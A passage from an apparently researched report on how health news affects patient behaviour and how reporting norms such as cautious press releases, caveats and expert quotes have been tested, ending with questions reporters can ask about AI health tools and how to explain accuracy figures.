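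Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, followed the same insurance database until September 2016. They also found a sudden jump in testing, but growth then slowed from 2% a month to 0.5%. Even without the jump, continued growth of 2% a month would have brought testing to the same level within about a year and a half. Some women may therefore have had a test sooner than they otherwise would have, though growth might have slowed anyway.

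In Britain, GPs refer women with a family history of breast cancer to specialist clinics. *The Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Barwell and colleagues, 2014) reports that these referrals rose at 21 centres from 1,981 in June and July 2012 to 4,847 in the same months of 2013. In November and December they were still 32% higher than a year earlier. New national guidance on familial breast cancer, published on June 26, 2013, might also explain the rise, but referrals had already jumped in May. Referrals for other inherited cancers did not rise substantially at the six centres that could supply figures.

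Researchers disagree about whether the women who responded were those at high risk. The Genomics Education Programme's *Genomics and the ‘Angelina Jolie effect’* reports that the share of tested women who then had a mastectomy fell from 10% to 7% in Desai and Jena's data. This suggests that many of the additional women were at lower risk. But at the Manchester clinic in Evans and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the women referred in 2013 met the criteria for an appointment, about the same share as in the two previous years. British GPs may have turned away low-risk women before they reached a clinic.

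It is also unclear whether the article led to more surgery. Desai and Jena found no overall change in mastectomies. Liede and colleagues left out women who already had breast or ovarian cancer, and found that preventive mastectomies increased faster after the article. When they also left out women with very early, non-invasive cancers, the change in growth rate was no longer statistically significant.

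### Hydroxychloroquine and the White House

The hydroxychloroquine episode is a closer match for overtrust, because many people acted on a hope the evidence did not support. Doctors normally prescribe the drug for lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and malaria. In March 2020 it received heavy coverage as a possible COVID-19 treatment, and President Trump called it a "potential game changer" on March 19, according to the timeline in *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine's Efficacy*.

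In March 2020, American pharmacies filled about 222,000 new prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine and its relative chloroquine, 7.2 times as many as in March 2019 (Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues, 2020, *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty Following Initial Reports*). Specialists who rarely prescribed the drugs, such as eye doctors and anaesthetists, wrote about 80 times as many new prescriptions for them as a year earlier. By May, the total was close to normal. The FDA had authorised emergency use of the drugs in hospitals in March and warned about heart problems in April, so its decisions probably explain part of both the rise and the fall.

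Many of the people who collected the drug were existing patients, not people hoping to treat COVID-19. Almost half of the extra American prescriptions in March went to people already taking one of the drugs. In Australia, existing patients accounted for 78% of that month's spike, according to *Changes in dispensing of medicines proposed for re-purposing*. They had good reason to stock up if they expected a shortage. News coverage can therefore increase the use of a treatment among people whose opinion of it has not changed.

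A more recent episode had better comparison groups. At a White House briefing in September 2025, officials linked acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy to autism and promoted leucovorin, a folate-based drug, as a treatment for autism. Emergency departments then ordered about 10% less acetaminophen for pregnant women than expected from the earlier trend, and new leucovorin prescriptions for children rose by 71%, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). Orders for women who were not pregnant did not change significantly, and neither did orders for the comparison drugs, as epocrates reports. It is hard to think of another cause that would have affected only these drugs and these patients in that week.

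The percentages are misleading about which change was larger. In the figures from HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing* (2026), the 10% fall was 22.5 fewer orders per 1,000 visits, while the 71% rise was 17.5 more prescriptions per 100,000 visits. Per visit, the change in acetaminophen orders was more than 100 times as large.

Neither episode isolates the effect of news coverage, because a president's claim also reaches people through live broadcasts, social media and conversation, and patients needed a doctor's cooperation to get the drugs. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* (Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues, 2026) compared daily news coverage with Google searches across American states. Coverage of hydroxychloroquine predicted searches for it on the same day much better than searches predicted coverage. But a remark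 at a briefing would increase both within hours, so this doesn't prove that the stories prompted the searches.

### What the cases have in common

Most of these effects were brief. The rise in patients stopping statins lasted six months, and the surge in new hydroxychloroquine prescriptions lasted about two. The effects per person were also small. Jolie's article led to about seven extra tests for every 100,000 insured women in the first three weeks. But news reaches so many people that eight lapsed prescriptions in 1,000 can affect hundreds of thousands of patients.

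People also seem to respond more when acting is easy. A patient can stop taking a statin by not renewing the prescription, but starting one requires an appointment, and having a breast removed requires much more. A *Lancet* review of planned health campaigns, summarised by The Communication Initiative, fits this pattern. It found that campaigns work better for occasional acts such as screening or vaccination than for daily habits such as diet, and that people need the relevant service nearby.

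These cases are a poor guide to ordinary coverage, because researchers chose them for being extraordinary. Cochrane's *Mass media communication can encourage increased utilisation of health services*, a review from 2002, has the same problem. It covers 20 interrupted time series, 15 about planned campaigns and five about news coverage. In all but one, the researchers concluded that the media had an effect. However, six of the studies had no statistical analysis, and nine used tests that ignored existing trends, which the design is meant to account for. The reviewers also warn of publication bias, since researchers who find no effect may never publish. Most health stories probably have no measurable effect on behaviour.

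### Would people respond to AI stories in the same way?

Someone who reads a hopeful story about AI diagnosis can try a chatbot immediately, for free and without a doctor's approval. If ease matters as much as the drug cases suggest, admiring coverage should lead people to try a chatbot more readily than it leads them to get a prescription. Even a brief effect could have lasting results, because someone who tries a chatbot out of curiosity may keep using it long after forgetting the story.

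Chatbots also differ from statins in how much users can learn from experience. Patients can't feel a statin preventing a heart attack, so they have little personal experience to weigh against a frightening headline. Chatbot users get an answer within seconds and can judge it. A plainly bad answer may make them doubt a story that overstated what the chatbot can do, but a wrong answer that sounds right may make them believe the story more. In the experiments on hidden authorship, people trusted doubtful answers almost as much as good ones.

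Experience with a treatment may not make patients less responsive to news about it. After the statin coverage, the odds of stopping rose by 23% among patients who had taken statins continuously for more than a year, and by 10% among newer patients. This is weak evidence about chatbots, though, because patients learn very little about whether statins work from taking them for a year.

News can change how people use chatbots. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with the US Department of Defense. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% that Saturday, according to Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement*. On March 2, Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). Many of the people who uninstalled ChatGPT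 were presumably objecting to OpenAI's conduct and had no new reason to doubt the chatbot's answers. Their response still suggests that bad news about one chatbot may lead people to switch to another instead of returning to their doctor.

The 295% figure is the relative increase in uninstalls, not the share of users who left. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000 do. Politis wrongly reported that ChatGPT had previously had "daily uninstall rates of around 9 per cent". At that rate, the app would have lost most of its users within weeks. Sensor Tower's 9% was the average change in uninstalls from one day to the next.

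### The argument from rising use

The share of American adults who ask AI about their health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF. Many alarming stories about chatbots appeared during those two years. The increase makes it unlikely that these stories caused use to collapse, but it doesn't show that people ignored them.

The polls can't rule out a smaller effect, because there is no estimate of how much use would have grown without the stories. If it would have reached 33%, the coverage would have kept four in every 100 adults from becoming regular users, and the polls would still show rapid growth. Other forces were pushing use upwards at the time. Chatbots improved, companies promoted them, and downloads of AI apps surged in 2025, according to *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*.

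In the Danish statin study, people who started statins when there was more negative coverage were more likely to stop taking them. This happened even though the share of Danes aged 40 or older who took statins rose from under 1% to 11% between 1995 and 2010. A rise in overall use therefore doesn't show that negative stories made no difference.

Two polls nearly two years apart would also miss a drop that lasted only a few months, as the statin effect did. A better test would use weekly counts of conversations, which companies such as OpenAI have but outside researchers generally don't. Researchers could pick a widely covered event with a clear date, such as a lawsuit over a suicide, and check whether conversations about emotional distress fell below their earlier trend. They could compare these with conversations about cooking or spreadsheets on the same chatbot, as glaucoma drugs were used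 for comparison with statins. A new model released that week would probably affect all of these subjects, while a story about suicide should mainly affect conversations about distress.

Even weekly counts of chatbot use would not show changes in how much people rely on the answers. After reading about a chatbot's mistakes, a woman might ask it just as many questions as before but phone her doctor about the worrying answers. Her use would look the same in the company's data. To detect such a change, researchers would need to ask the same people, before and after a story about chatbot mistakes, what they did with the last advice a chatbot gave them.

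## Reporting norms that have been tested

Researchers have tested only a little of the advice in guides to health reporting. In the strongest test, researchers changed press releases before journalists saw them, whereas the Cardiff group's earlier studies could only compare releases with stories. All of this research concerns health news in general rather than news about AI.

### Matching claims to the evidence

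Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial whose participants were 312 press releases. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, sent in their drafts. The researchers assigned each draft to one of four groups at random and suggested changes to the wording:

- For 64 releases, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence. A release about an observational study would use wording such as "may improve" or "is linked to", while a release about an experiment could say "improves".
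- For 79, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.
- For 80, they suggested both changes.
- For the other 89, the control group, they suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Two researchers then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed, without knowing which group each release had been in.

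The team's intention-to-treat analysis compared the groups as randomised, whether or not the press office had taken the advice. Its as-treated analysis compared releases by their published content, regardless of group.

| What the news stories contained | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
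| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The first two columns of figures come from the intention-to-treat analysis, in which only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. That difference came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that received only the first suggestion. In the as-treated analysis, all three differences were large.

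The two analyses give different results mainly because the suggestions changed so few releases. Of the 144 releases in the two groups that could receive advice on matching claims, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the advice for another 24, which left 35 that changed. In releases about observational studies, 91% of main claims were suitably cautious with the suggestions, compared with 82% without them. If the wording of releases explained the whole 28-point gap in the as-treated analysis, that nine-point difference would improve the news by only two or three points, which is close to the two-point difference between the randomised groups.

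The randomised result therefore fits the idea that cautious releases produce cautious news, but it fits almost as well if they don't. The as-treated result can't settle the matter because, as in the Cardiff group's earlier comparisons, nobody assigned the differences at random. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that journalists are known to work from releases.

The trial found no clear sign that more cautious press releases get less coverage. News outlets covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the claims to the evidence. When the researchers suggested including a statement about cause and effect, 53% of releases got coverage, compared with 56% without the suggestion. That difference could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of five or six percentage points. In the as-treated analysis, releases with such a statement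 got more coverage (66% against 52%), perhaps because press officers take more trouble over studies they expect to be big news.

### What happened after the 2014 study

The Cardiff group's first study of exaggeration in universities' press releases, published in the *BMJ* in December 2014, attracted a lot of attention from press officers. To see whether their habits changed, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, using releases from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*.

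The analysis covered 98 releases about observational research whose papers had not claimed to show a cause. The share of releases that claimed one anyway fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. Only statements such as "causes" or "can cause" counted as overstatement. This definition was narrower than the original study's, because readers do not consistently see "might cause" as a stronger claim than "is linked to".

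The fall does not show that the study changed anyone's behaviour. Other people were criticising health news at the time, and press offices change staff. There was also no comparison group, such as press offices in a country where the study had received little attention. The 2014 rate may also have been unusually high. By a similar definition, the rate was 19% in the 2011 releases, before rising to 28% in 2014 and then falling to 13%, and that last figure could plausibly be between 6% and 25%. Bratton and colleagues discuss most of these possibilities and describe their evidence as correlational.

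The rate of overstatement in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, which could be due to chance. A large fall was unlikely, because some stories overstate the findings even when the press release does not. Bratton and colleagues calculate that the improvement in the releases would have reduced the rate in the news only to about 22%.

### Do caveats survive, and do they bore readers?

Caveats reach the news much more often when the press release includes them. In the Cardiff group's combined data on universities and journals, Sumner and colleagues found that the odds of a caveat in a story were more than nine times higher if the release had one. Even then, most stories omit the caveat. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, four in five stories left out the release's statement about cause and effect.

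*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four sets of experiments on whether caveats confuse or bore readers, a concern that may lead writers to leave them out. In the first, people read short news stories that ended with no caveat, a general one saying that more research was needed, or a specific one that also explained why. On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points, and the specific one lowered them by about 19. Interest ratings differed by less than half a point, and caveats did not make the stories seem harder to understand.

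In a later experiment, stories chosen for their appealing subjects scored ten points higher for interest than stories on duller ones, while caveats again made almost no difference.

The team also tried nonsense caveats, which opened with words like "One limitation" but then described something that was not a limitation. Readers still rated the researchers as about six points less confident. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. But a reader who responds only to the word "limitation" has not learned which claim to doubt. If every story carried such a sentence, readers might discount strong studies along with weak ones, much as a general warning about chatbots could lower trust in good and bad answers equally.

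To find out what editors might do, the team asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to decide which press releases deserved a story. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices. When the students explained their decisions about releases with caveats, they gave 17 reasons related to the need for caution and 306 other reasons, such as novelty or the size of the audience. But all 17 were reasons for rejecting a release, so caveats did count against a few. Working editors may also be less patient than students.

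The experiments did not test whether caveats change what people do, or whether anyone remembers them a week later. The participants were also paid to read to the end, where the caveats were, while many news readers stop sooner.

Caution may also make people less likely to share a story on social media. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) used software to score the uncertainty in more than two million Twitter posts about research findings. Posts that expressed more uncertainty were shared less often, and an experiment with posts written by an LLM showed the same pattern. A cautious story may therefore get into the newspaper and interest its readers, yet reach fewer people through sharing than a bolder one.

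### Asking an independent expert

Reporters are often told to call someone who had no part in the study. In *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019) examined 668 British stories from 2011 and 185 Dutch ones from 2015, all based on press releases about health research, and counted how many quoted an independent expert. Only 7.5% of the British stories and 7.0% of the Dutch ones did. Yet all the newspapers the team contacted said it was important to quote one or two.

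The researchers could check a causal claim in 658 stories. Of the 46 that quoted an independent expert, six (13%) exaggerated the claim, compared with 28% of the rest. This result is encouraging but fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 46 had exaggerated. Reporters who call an outside expert may also be more careful to begin with.

New quotes in general made no difference to how often stories contained exaggeration. About 28% of stories with a quote that was not in the press release contained it, compared with 26% of stories without one. Most new quotes in the British stories came from the study's own authors, so asking them for a new comment doesn't seem to protect against exaggeration.

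Outside commenters are not always expert or independent. Bossema and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a quarter of the commenters lacked relevant expertise and a third of the comments involved a financial conflict of interest. But counting quotes misses some of the good that experts do, because no story runs when an expert persuades a reporter that a study is too weak to cover.

### HealthNewsReview's ten criteria

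HealthNewsReview, whose grades for American health news were mostly poor on costs, benefits and harms, used the most complete set of norms. Gary Schwitzer, a former CNN health reporter, borrowed them from Media Doctor Australia, a website that researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales launched in 2004. As Schwitzer (2024) sets them out, a story about a treatment, test, product or procedure should:

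1. discuss what it costs
2. quantify its benefits
3. explain and quantify its harms
4. show a grasp of the quality of the evidence
5. avoid disease-mongering, such as presenting baldness or a mere risk factor as an illness
6. use independent sources and identify conflicts of interest
7. compare it with existing alternatives
8. make clear whether people can get it
9. establish what is really new about it
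10. go beyond the news release.

The reviewers came from journalism, medicine, public health and health services research. They graded more than 2,600 stories, and reviewed 600 news releases using slightly different criteria. The project emailed journalists after reviewing their work.

HealthNewsReview.org was expensive to run, with a budget of about $850,000 a year in its later years, according to Undark's *With Funding Scarce, HealthNewsReview.org Hurtles Toward Closure* (2018). Schwitzer refused money from industry and insisted on three reviewers per story, a decision that he told Nieman Lab "probably did sign our death sentence". After its main funder withdrew, it stopped publishing reviews in December 2018, and Schwitzer took the site down in 2022. Its Australian and Canadian counterparts had already closed for lack of money.

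Nobody has shown that the grading improved the news. HealthNewsReview's grades rose over the years, but during that time it stopped routinely reviewing television, which had scored poorly. With television excluded, only the improvement in avoiding disease-mongering was statistically significant. *Media Reporting of Health Interventions* reports that in Australia the share of stories that covered harms adequately rose from 13% to 18%, while the share that covered the evidence adequately barely changed. Neither project compared graded outlets with ungraded ones. *An Analysis of News Media Coverage of Complementary and Alternative Medicine* found no convincing improvement in stories about alternative medicine and called for a controlled study of more active feedback.

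Some journalists used the criteria. Ivan Oransky gave the checklist to his staff at Reuters and to his journalism students, and other reporters showed it to editors who wanted to cut a paragraph on harms or costs. Maggie Fox of NBC News told Undark that the reviewers were "mean-spirited" and that their criteria required very long stories. She had a point about very short items. In *HealthNewsReview.org* (Schwitzer, 2007), the examples of one-star stories ran from 106 to 244 words. But two newspaper stories earned five stars with 529 and 566 words, so a story didn't have to be very long to score well.

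### Where to act first

The reasons to start with press offices are mostly practical. One release can lead to dozens of stories, and press officers seem willing to change. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of the participating offices' releases about observational research included an explicit caveat about cause and effect. During the trial, more than 30% of the drafts had one before the researchers suggested anything.

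Better press releases would still leave a good deal of overstatement. In the 2014 and 2015 data, 16% of stories overstated the findings even when the release did not, which is about half the overall rate in early 2014. Press officers may also follow a norm without helping readers much. In interviews described in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, they thought it important that a release include caveats, but not necessarily where the caveats appeared, even though one in the last paragraph is the easiest to lose.

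Newsrooms can catch what press offices miss. The most promising way to do this is to employ specialist health journalists, but they cost money and a checklist can't replace them. In *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?*, Wilson, Robertson and colleagues (2010) found that Australian stories by specialist health journalists scored higher than those by less experienced writers.

Neither approach deals with overstatement in the papers themselves. Bratton and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the 168 papers in their wider sample made causal claims based on correlational evidence. The follow-up left such papers out of its main results, so its rates of overstatement don't include claims that were already overstated in the paper. Only researchers, reviewers and journal editors can correct those claims before a press officer writes the release.

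For university research, press offices are still the best place to start. Changing a few words in a press release takes little effort, and the evidence that it helps, though imperfect, is better than the evidence for grading or expert quotes. Press offices can do this before the papers themselves are fixed, since the scientists who write the papers usually approve the releases too.

A more basic objection is that only people who already take care follow voluntary norms. The nine press offices chose to join the trial, and Adams and colleagues suspect that they may already have been changing their practices. Similarly, Fiscutean and Rosu found that both science-focused and general outlets expressed more scientific uncertainty early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but only the science-focused ones were still doing so by its declared end. The Australian current affairs programmes that promoted cellulite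 cures and untested cancer treatments had the lowest scores in Media Doctor's data and did not improve while it was grading them.

The objection is weaker for press releases than for newsroom checklists. A hurried reporter who copies a release with a cautious headline will copy the headline too, even without having agreed to any norm. But this works only if the press office is careful, and neither the trial nor the follow-up included companies promoting their own products.

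## What a story about an AI health tool should tell the reader

A story could satisfy all ten of HealthNewsReview's criteria and still mislead readers about an AI tool. The criteria suit drugs and procedures, which stay much the same from year to year. A chatbot can change while keeping its name, and how well it works depends partly on what its user types. Its makers may also have tested it without patients, or against doctors working under unusual rules. Reporters need to ask some extra questions to cover these differences.

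### Existing advice for reporters

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), is the most detailed list of mistakes. It sorts them into four groups: flawed comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, reliance on self-interested sources, and neglect of limitations. Pitfall 17 is citing a figure such as "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was calculated.

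The post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* introduces a list compiled after an analysis of more than 50 stories from five outlets. One was a 2019 CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study it covered had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. CNN led with the tools' success and raised the weak evidence only at the end, by quoting an expert who considered it the study's real message. The picture showed a robot arm shaking a human hand, although the study was about software that finds patterns in medical images.

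Kapoor and Narayanan did not estimate how common each pitfall is or test whether avoiding the pitfalls changes what readers believe. Some of their list is also debatable. They count comparisons with human skill as a pitfall because these comparisons hide how narrow the tools are. But patients sometimes have to choose between a tool and a person, and a comparison can help them if the story gives the conditions under which it was made.

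The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, issued guidance on covering AI in August 2023. It advises reporters not to quote company representatives about the power of their technology without checking their claims (Poynter, 2023). Reporters should also avoid giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). Talking Biz News reports that a later edition of the stylebook has an expanded chapter on AI.

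The Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ) offers advice more specific to medicine. In *Is AI making health care more human?*, Fink (2025) summarises a test devised by the reporter LaVonne Roberts, who asks what problem a tool solves, how people handled that problem without AI, how the tool would fit into clinical work and how good the evidence is. Roberts considers it "a massive red flag" if the makers can't explain how their tool fails.

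A reporter who follows this advice could still miss a lot. Roberts's example of good evidence is a model that predicts hospital readmissions better than doctors do. Fink's summary leaves out how many doctors took part, what information they had, and whether anyone has used the model to keep a patient out of hospital.

### Eight questions

For an AI health tool, a reporter should try to find out:

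1. Which version did the researchers test, and when?
2. On what cases?
3. Against whom, and under what restrictions?
4. With real users, or with the model alone?
5. What errors did it make, and how much harm could they do?
6. Who paid?
7. What has a regulator checked?
8. Can readers get the same tool?

Most of the answers should be in the research paper, because reporting standards already call for them. CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for studies of models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. CHART, the newest of the three, has 12 items for studies in which researchers put health questions to chatbots and assess the responses (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*).

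| Question | CONSORT-AI | TRIPOD+AI | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version of the algorithm | Dates of the patient data | Model name, version, release date and dates of the questions |
| Cases | Which patients and which data qualified | Setting, eligibility, and how test data differed from development data | The questions and their sources |
| Comparison | What each group in the trial received | No item on comparison with doctors | Any comparator, and the standard for a correct answer |
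| Users | Expertise users needed, and how outputs affected decisions | Expertise users will need | Who wrote the questions |
| Errors and harm | Analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one | Performance in key subgroups | Harmful, biased or misleading answers |
| Funding | Funders and their role | Funders and their role | Funders and their role |
| Regulation | A regulatory reference for the version, if available | No item | No item |
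| Access | Whether and how others can get the tool | Restrictions on access or reuse | How the researchers reached the model |

Researchers often leave these details out. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 early chatbot studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the questions or the number of prompts. A paper can also follow a reporting standard fully and still describe a poor study, because the standards govern what researchers disclose, not how well they test a tool.

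A story should say which version of a chatbot was tested, because the same name may refer to different underlying models over time, according to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*. In April 2026, George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice*, a tip sheet for journalists, reported that "ChatGPT, Gemini, and others" had struggled to provide accurate medical information. Its figures match those from the audit that found half of chatbots' answers problematic, which researchers had run 14 months earlier. The tip sheet also repeated the *Washington Post*'s mistake about the share of dangerous answers.

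Reporters should ask which cases an AI health tool was tested on and what it was compared with, because a score means little without that information. Readers can't tell from "four times more accurate" that Microsoft's system was tested on exceptionally hard cases and compared with doctors who couldn't look anything up.

The fourth question is how well people do with the model compared with how well it does alone. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) got this right by reporting how often participants in the Oxford trial reached the right answer. Training can also affect the result. One of the researchers in the 2024 trial of 50 doctors, cited by ICT&Health, said that many of the doctors using ChatGPT did not know they could paste in the patient's whole record. A story that reported only the small benefit would have left out a possible reason it was small.

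A story should say what kinds of errors the tool makes, because an overall score counts sending someone with a cold to the doctor unnecessarily the same as telling someone with a stroke to rest, which could kill them. Liu and colleagues included error analysis in CONSORT-AI partly because AI can make mistakes that are hard for people to foresee or detect, and the same mistake could occur wherever the software is used. When the harm is a suicide, reporters also need to follow the guidelines on covering suicide.

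Funding matters for any treatment, but the people who build an AI tool often test it too. Blum, in a primer for AHCJ, advises reporters to ask every interviewee about financial ties and to mention any in the story. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane thinks reporters who simply repeat a model producer's claims become "a PR machine themselves", according to Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*. Company funding doesn't make a result wrong, but it is a good reason to interview someone outside the company.

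Attributing a claim to the company that made it helps readers, but they also need to know whether anyone else has checked it. *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026) introduced ChatGPT Health as a product that "the company says" can analyse medical records, which showed readers whose claim it was. For a regulated device, the story should also specify what the regulator checked, because readers can't tell this from the words "FDA-cleared".

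Answering the last question protects readers who go looking for the tool. Nobody could download Therabot when the stories about its trial appeared. The doctors in the 2024 trial had the paid version of ChatGPT, so a reader with a free account might have got something less capable.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 people for a disease that ten of them have. The tool has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people who are ill, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of the people who are healthy.

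| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, so "90% accurate" is true. But only nine of the 108 people it flags are ill, or about 8%. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to one, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces 99 false alarms, when only ten people are ill.

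Someone who read the headline "AI spots disease with 90% accuracy" and was then flagged by the tool would probably think she had a 90% chance of being ill. A better headline would be "AI test finds nine in ten cases, with 11 false alarms for each one". It is longer and less exciting, but it shows her that a positive result is a reason for another test, not a diagnosis. Whether 11 false alarms are too many depends on the follow-up. The tool may be well worth using if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but probably not if it is surgery.

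Accuracy can be a misleading measure for rare diseases. If 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, a program that declared everyone healthy would be 99% accurate, which is better than the real tool, even though it would never find a case.

The same tool would look much better in a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients had the disease. It would flag 270 ill people and 70 healthy ones, so about 79% of those flagged would be ill. This is why Collins and colleagues want papers to describe the setting and the intended patients, and why a reporter can't apply a figure from a hospital study to an app for the general public.

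They also ask for confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a figure is. If the 90% sensitivity came from finding nine of only ten ill people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Reporting on real tools can include figures that a doctor or patient can use. A 2025 report by the Constructive Institute, a Danish journalism centre, describes a model that predicts which psychiatric patients will later need involuntary admission. About 36 of every 100 patients it flagged were admitted, and 97 of every 100 it rated low-risk were not. The same report repeats a Danish region's claim that an AI system recognises fractures with "95 to 98 percent accuracy", but readers can't tell from that figure how many fractures the system misses.

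### Facts that raise trust

Answering the eight questions would make a story more informative, but it might not make readers' trust in the tool more appropriate. The closest test is *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026). It describes two experiments with 340 American patients, who read labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots.

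In the first experiment, each person saw 16 pairs of labels that varied in eight facts, and chose which watch they would trust more. Mentioning regulatory approval made people 19 percentage points more likely to trust a watch, and high rather than low performance added 17 points. Testing on outside patients (external validation) added only three points compared with internal testing.

The effect of performance is encouraging, because well-calibrated trust should rise and fall with it. The effect of approval is harder to judge, because Zhu and colleagues varied approval separately from performance, so people's extra trust in approved watches did not depend on those watches being more accurate.

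In the second experiment, people saw one label at a time. When the label mentioned approval, the odds of a stronger intention to seek a second opinion were 37% lower. High performance on the label also seemed to reduce that intention, but the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A true statement can raise trust without improving calibration. In an invented example, one watch is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but people expect both to be right 70% of the time. They trust the good watch too little by 20 points and the poor one too much by 10. When they learn that both have approval, they raise their estimates to 80%. They now underestimate the good watch by only 10 points but overestimate the poor one by 20, and they still can't tell which is better.

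The experiments can't show whether anything like this happened, because the watch was hypothetical and had no real performance to compare with people's trust. The participants were also volunteers from a health research registry, more than three-quarters had a university degree, and everyone was asked to imagine that their own healthcare provider had recommended the watch. The FDA funded the work but had no role in the design or analysis. A reporter should mention the funding because the result was that regulatory approval inspires trust.

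Zhu and colleagues favour giving patients these facts but warn that reassuring messages can create misplaced confidence. They suggest explaining technical points by describing what they mean for patients. A reporter could replace "lacks external validation" with "the researchers tested it only at the hospital that built it, so it may work less well at yours". A reporter who writes "FDA-cleared" should briefly explain what the clearance required.

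### Objections

An editor might reply that no news story has room for eight answers. But most of them are short, as this invented passage shows:

> Company-funded researchers ran the March 2026 version of the tool on the records of 1,000 adults at one hospital. It flagged nine of the ten who had the disease and gave 99 false alarms. The researchers did not test whether patients do better when doctors use it. The FDA cleared it as similar to an older device, and hospitals are now buying a newer version.

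That is a little over 60 words, and it answers every question except the third, which doesn't apply because nobody compared the tool with doctors. A very short item could keep only the facts most likely to change what a reader does. For a symptom chatbot, those are probably the tool's results with real users and its most dangerous kind of error.

Time is a harder problem, since a reporter on deadline may not be able to read a paper closely. But the reporter can send the eight questions to the press office in a minute. If the company doesn't answer one, the story can say so, because "the company did not say which version it tested" is useful to readers too.

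Companies can also object, often correctly, that researchers tested an outdated model. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, a study of advice on hand, foot and mouth disease, tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* cautions that its findings describe answers from one period and are not permanent rankings.

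The simplest way to keep a story about a test accurate is to use the past tense and give the date. "Chatbots gave problematic answers to half the questions in a February 2025 test" will still be true in 2030. A reporter can add that a newer version exists but shouldn't assume it is better at the same task, because updates can introduce new faults. Liu and colleagues warn that even small software changes could seriously affect safety. The Constructive Institute recommends follow-up stories, which would suit AI because a second test of the same tool is often news.

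Another objection is that people skip caveats, and many do, especially when the caveats come last. Kapoor and Narayanan list that placement as a separate pitfall. The important limits should therefore go into the main claim, as in the headline about false alarms, which leaves no separate caveat to skip. This won't work for every limit, and the weak response to external validation suggests that some readers will see a fact and draw no conclusion from it.

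The most serious objection is that this scrutiny could scare people away from useful tools. In a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says of chatbots that "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it". A story that lists a chatbot's errors but doesn't compare them with the errors people make without one could harm such a patient.

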